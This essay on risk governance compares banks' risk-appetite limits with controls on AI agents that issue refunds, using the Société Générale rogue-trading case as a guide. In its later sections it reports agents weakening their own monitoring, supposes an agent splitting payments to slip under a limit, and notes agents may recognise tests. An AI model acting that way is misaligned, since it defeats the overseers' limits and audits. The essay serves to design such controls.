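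Supervisors addressed part of Power's criticism by including written boundaries and wider audits in the 2013 Principles, but a firm can treat these as mere paperwork too. The auditor Norman Marks calls risk appetite a flawed concept that many firms must still use. He wants auditors to ask whether the people taking risks, including managers who take too little risk, have current guidance that fits the business.

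Marks's main objection is that nobody can define in advance every risk decision-makers might take. This is a serious problem for a bank, which can't give a lending officer a complete list of permitted acts. It is less serious for the refund agent, because software can block every tool that isn't on its allow-list. The directors don't have to foresee each bad action if the agent can take only a few kinds of action. An agent with a web browser and a general-purpose computer is much closer to the lending officer, because it can act in too many ways to list.

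### No common unit and no reserve

A bank can move risk allowance from one desk to another because it measures both desks' risk in money, but the retailer has no common unit for wrong refunds, exposed addresses and failed orders.

An organisation could put a dollar value on each kind of harm. Suppose the directors valued each exposed address at $100. A manager who cut refund errors by $50,000 could then claim room for 500 more exposed addresses, but the customers whose addresses leaked would gain nothing from the better refunds. It is safer to keep a separate tolerance for each kind of harm, in its own unit, and let only the directors weigh one against another. The drawback is that they can't tell whether total risk has risen when one agent becomes more accurate and another leaks more data.

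Portilla objected that even in banks, risk limits don't simply add up, because one business may offset the risks of another, so shifting allowance between them can raise the bank's total risk. The same would happen at the retailer if it halved the work of an agent that reviews refunds and gave the allowance to the agent that pays them. The total allowance would stay the same, but more false claims would get through.

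Capital also absorbs losses. If the invented bank loses £18 million, its depositors still get their money. The retailer can use cash to cover some of the harm its agents do, but it needs a different kind of reserve for the rest.

| Harm | What can absorb it |
|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Cash, and the day for which the system holds each payment |
| Deleted records | Copies that the agent can't reach |
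| Website failure | The previous version, and staff who can take orders by telephone |
| Exposed addresses | Nothing; money compensates customers but doesn't make the addresses private again |

A firm can measure these reserves. If staff can restore yesterday's records in four hours, the retailer can undo a day of the agent's work but loses four hours of service. If nobody has tried restoring the copies, the retailer shouldn't count them as a reserve. There is no reserve for exposed addresses, so the retailer has to rely on restricting what the agent can see.

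### Short histories and fast failures

Lenders have decades of records on how many borrowers default, but the retailer's agent may have a new model every few months. A clerk who checks 100 payments a week needs 30 weeks without finding an error to support a claim that the error rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent. If the supplier replaces the model after 17 weeks, the clerk will have checked 1,700 payments. Even with no errors, that supports a limit of only about 0.18 per cent, and the clerk must start again with the new model.

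Banks face this problem on their trading desks, where positions change daily and last year's profits are a poor guide to tomorrow's risk. A common solution is to calculate what past market movements would do to today's positions. The retailer can similarly run old claims through a new model, and it has an advantage over the bank because it sees the model's decisions instead of estimating them. Running thousands of old claims with known answers might take one night.

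Both methods are limited by past data, which shows only the market crashes that have happened and the frauds that someone has caught. Replaying old claims therefore gives good evidence about common errors, perhaps better than a lender has about its newest loans, but very little about rare disasters.

Speed is a less fundamental difference, since Knight Capital's software already acted faster than its staff could respond in 2012. The main change is that software must restrict an agent before staff discuss the breach, whereas banks often reduce the risk only after that discussion.

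### Harm to outsiders, with no supervisor

A firm that sets its own risk tolerance will tend to count mainly its own losses. Board Agenda (2018) gives the example of Goldman Sachs in the subprime crisis, whose measurements helped managers contain the bank's financial risk but did not cover conflicts of interest with its clients.

Suppose a leak of customer data would cost the retailer $2 million and its customers another $10 million that they couldn't recover. A safeguard costing $60,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2 to 1 per cent.

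| | Cost of a leak | Yearly benefit of the safeguard | Worth $60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the retailer's losses only | $2m | $20,000 | No |
| Counting everyone's losses | $12m | $120,000 | Yes |

The directors could reject the safeguard, stay within their own tolerance and still impose a risk that society would want them to reduce. They could avoid this by counting customers' losses in full when they set the tolerance, but a rival that didn't would have lower costs. A law that made firms compensate their customers in full, $10 million in this case, would give the retailer and its rival the same reason to pay for the safeguard.

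Banks have this problem too, because taxpayers may have to rescue them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the very largest banks had higher tail risk, which would make sense if they expected a rescue. Supervisors therefore set a minimum level of capital rather than relying on each bank's own risk appetite. A bank's board may choose to hold more capital than the minimum, but not less.

Most firms that run agents have no supervisor to set such a minimum or to ask why a breach has lasted six months. Some evidence suggests that pressure from supervisors matters. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) studied 91 US bank holding companies before and after a 2018 law removed some of the rules on them. Large banks that benefited from the change took more risk and became more profitable, and how much more risk they took depended on their internal governance.

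This is partly encouraging for an unsupervised firm, because good governance seems to have made some difference when outside pressure eased. The studies of Dodd-Frank also suggest that a supervisor who only requires a committee achieves little. Still, the retailer has to find others who can refuse to do business with it. An insurer can ask for the results of a shutdown drill before it renews a policy, and a large customer can write the right to audit an agent into its contract. Neither will care about harm to strangers unless the law makes someone pay for it.

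AI companies are the hardest case. Having to pay compensation gives a firm a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $500 billion with a small chance of causing $5 trillion of damage would have reason to count no more than a tenth of that loss, even if the law made it liable for all of it.

### A risk-taker that responds to its limits

Controlling a risk by measuring it is easier when the thing being measured doesn't react to the measurement. A loan doesn't react, but a trader or an AI agent can.

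In January 2008 Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, lost €4.9 billion closing positions that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up in secret. He had bet about €50 billion on European share indices, more than the bank's own market value, although his desk's limit was €125 million. To make his exposure look small, he entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones, then removed or replaced them before other staff tried to confirm them. He knew how the checks worked because he had worked in the department that processed trades.

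The bank's internal inspectors reported in May 2008 that its controls had produced more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trading since 2006. Staff had generally followed their procedures, but when they asked Kerviel about an oddity, they often closed the query without finding out whether his explanation was true. In November 2007, the exchange Eurex had also asked the bank about his trades. Kerviel has always maintained that his managers knew what he was doing. A court convicted him in 2010, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of failings in the bank's own controls.

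Banks were therefore using risk limits on people who could lie about them, so the possibility that an agent may evade a control doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some internal agents had weakened their own monitoring, a problem Société Générale's inspectors would have recognised. An ordinary agent may not conceal anything as Kerviel did, but if its instructions reward it for clearing claims, it could start splitting payments simply because split payments go through.

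Several lessons from the case apply directly. One is to measure exposure before subtracting anything that is supposed to offset it. Société Générale's staff watched the difference between Kerviel's real and fictitious positions, and the bank had no limit on the total size of his positions. Portilla later asked supervisors to define a bank's risk profile by its exposures before and after such offsets. If the refund agent approves $60,000 of refunds in a day and records $25,000 of them as cancelled, the net figure is $35,000, which is under the daily limit of $40,000. The payment system should count the full $60,000 against the limit until the bank's records confirm the cancellations.

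Nobody should close an alert based only on an explanation from whoever caused it. If an agent explains an odd payment by saying that the customer sent a photograph, the clerk should open the photograph.

Kerviel also took almost no holiday in 2007. Many banks make traders take two weeks off at a stretch, so that a colleague has to run their positions and may notice irregularities. The retailer can run a similar check more easily than a bank, because an agent doesn't need paid leave. Every few months, it could give a week of the refund agent's claims to clerks and compare their approval rate with the agent's.

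Agents also differ from traders in important ways. Kerviel was one person who could work only so many hours, whereas if one copy of an agent finds a weakness, every copy can exploit it. The threat of prison or dismissal didn't stop Kerviel, but it does restrain most traders. It has no effect on an agent. On the other hand, the retailer can record everything the agent does, withdraw its access in seconds, and put it through the same situation 1,000 times to see how often it misbehaves. A bank could not run that test on a trader, though the result means little if the agent recognises that it is being tested.

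*Internal and external approaches to controlling rogue behaviour* argues that outside controls can't eliminate rogue trading, because markets change and banks have to innovate. It proposes moral leadership, so that traders take responsibility for keeping their risks acceptable. For agents, the nearest equivalent is the training that shapes how a model behaves. The AI company does this training, and the retailer can't do it or properly inspect it. A firm that buys an agent therefore has to rely more on outside controls than a bank does, even though they weren't enough in banks.

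### What to keep, change and give up

| Mechanism in banks | For agents | Why, or what to change |
|---|---|---|
| A written ceiling with an amount and a period | Keep | Managers need it whoever takes the risk |
| An independent person who can refuse a higher limit | Keep | The agent's owner still gains from more autonomy |
| Automatic limits on trades | Keep | The payment system can block refunds in the same way |
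| Audit that starts from original records | Keep | Agents leave more complete records than staff do |
| One total, divided among units | Change | Set a tolerance for each kind of harm, and cap the loss from one shared fault |
| Capital as a reserve | Change | Use backups, delayed payments and trained staff as well as cash |
| Loss history | Change | Replay old cases, and discard the result when the model changes |
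| Escalation of breaches | Change | Restrict the agent first, then report |
| Pay and dismissal as restraints on the risk-taker | Give up | Apply them to the agent's owner instead |
| Past losses as a guide to rare disasters | Give up | Limit access, so that the estimate matters less |
| The firm's own appetite as the standard for harm to outsiders | Give up | Somebody outside the firm has to set a minimum |

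Some of the mechanisms worth keeping have better support than others. Research on banks gives some support for independence backed by real authority, but almost none for appointing someone because a rule requires it. The case for automatic limits comes more from what happened without them than from comparisons of firms. The Cranfield study and common sense both support a written ceiling.

Changing a mechanism can also cost more than the table shows. A lender that improves its records benefits from them for years, while the retailer has to repeat its tests with every new model. If an agent saves a firm $30,000 a year but keeping the evidence current takes $40,000 of clerks' time, the firm should leave the work to people.

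How much a firm loses by giving up the last three mechanisms depends on what its agents can affect. The retailer loses little by going without them, because its refund agent's mistakes are mostly small, frequent and fixable with money. An AI company loses much more, because the harm it most needs to limit could be rare, irreversible and borne by people who never agreed to it. Bank supervisors would set a minimum that the board had to meet, but California's law and the European code still let AI companies choose their own.
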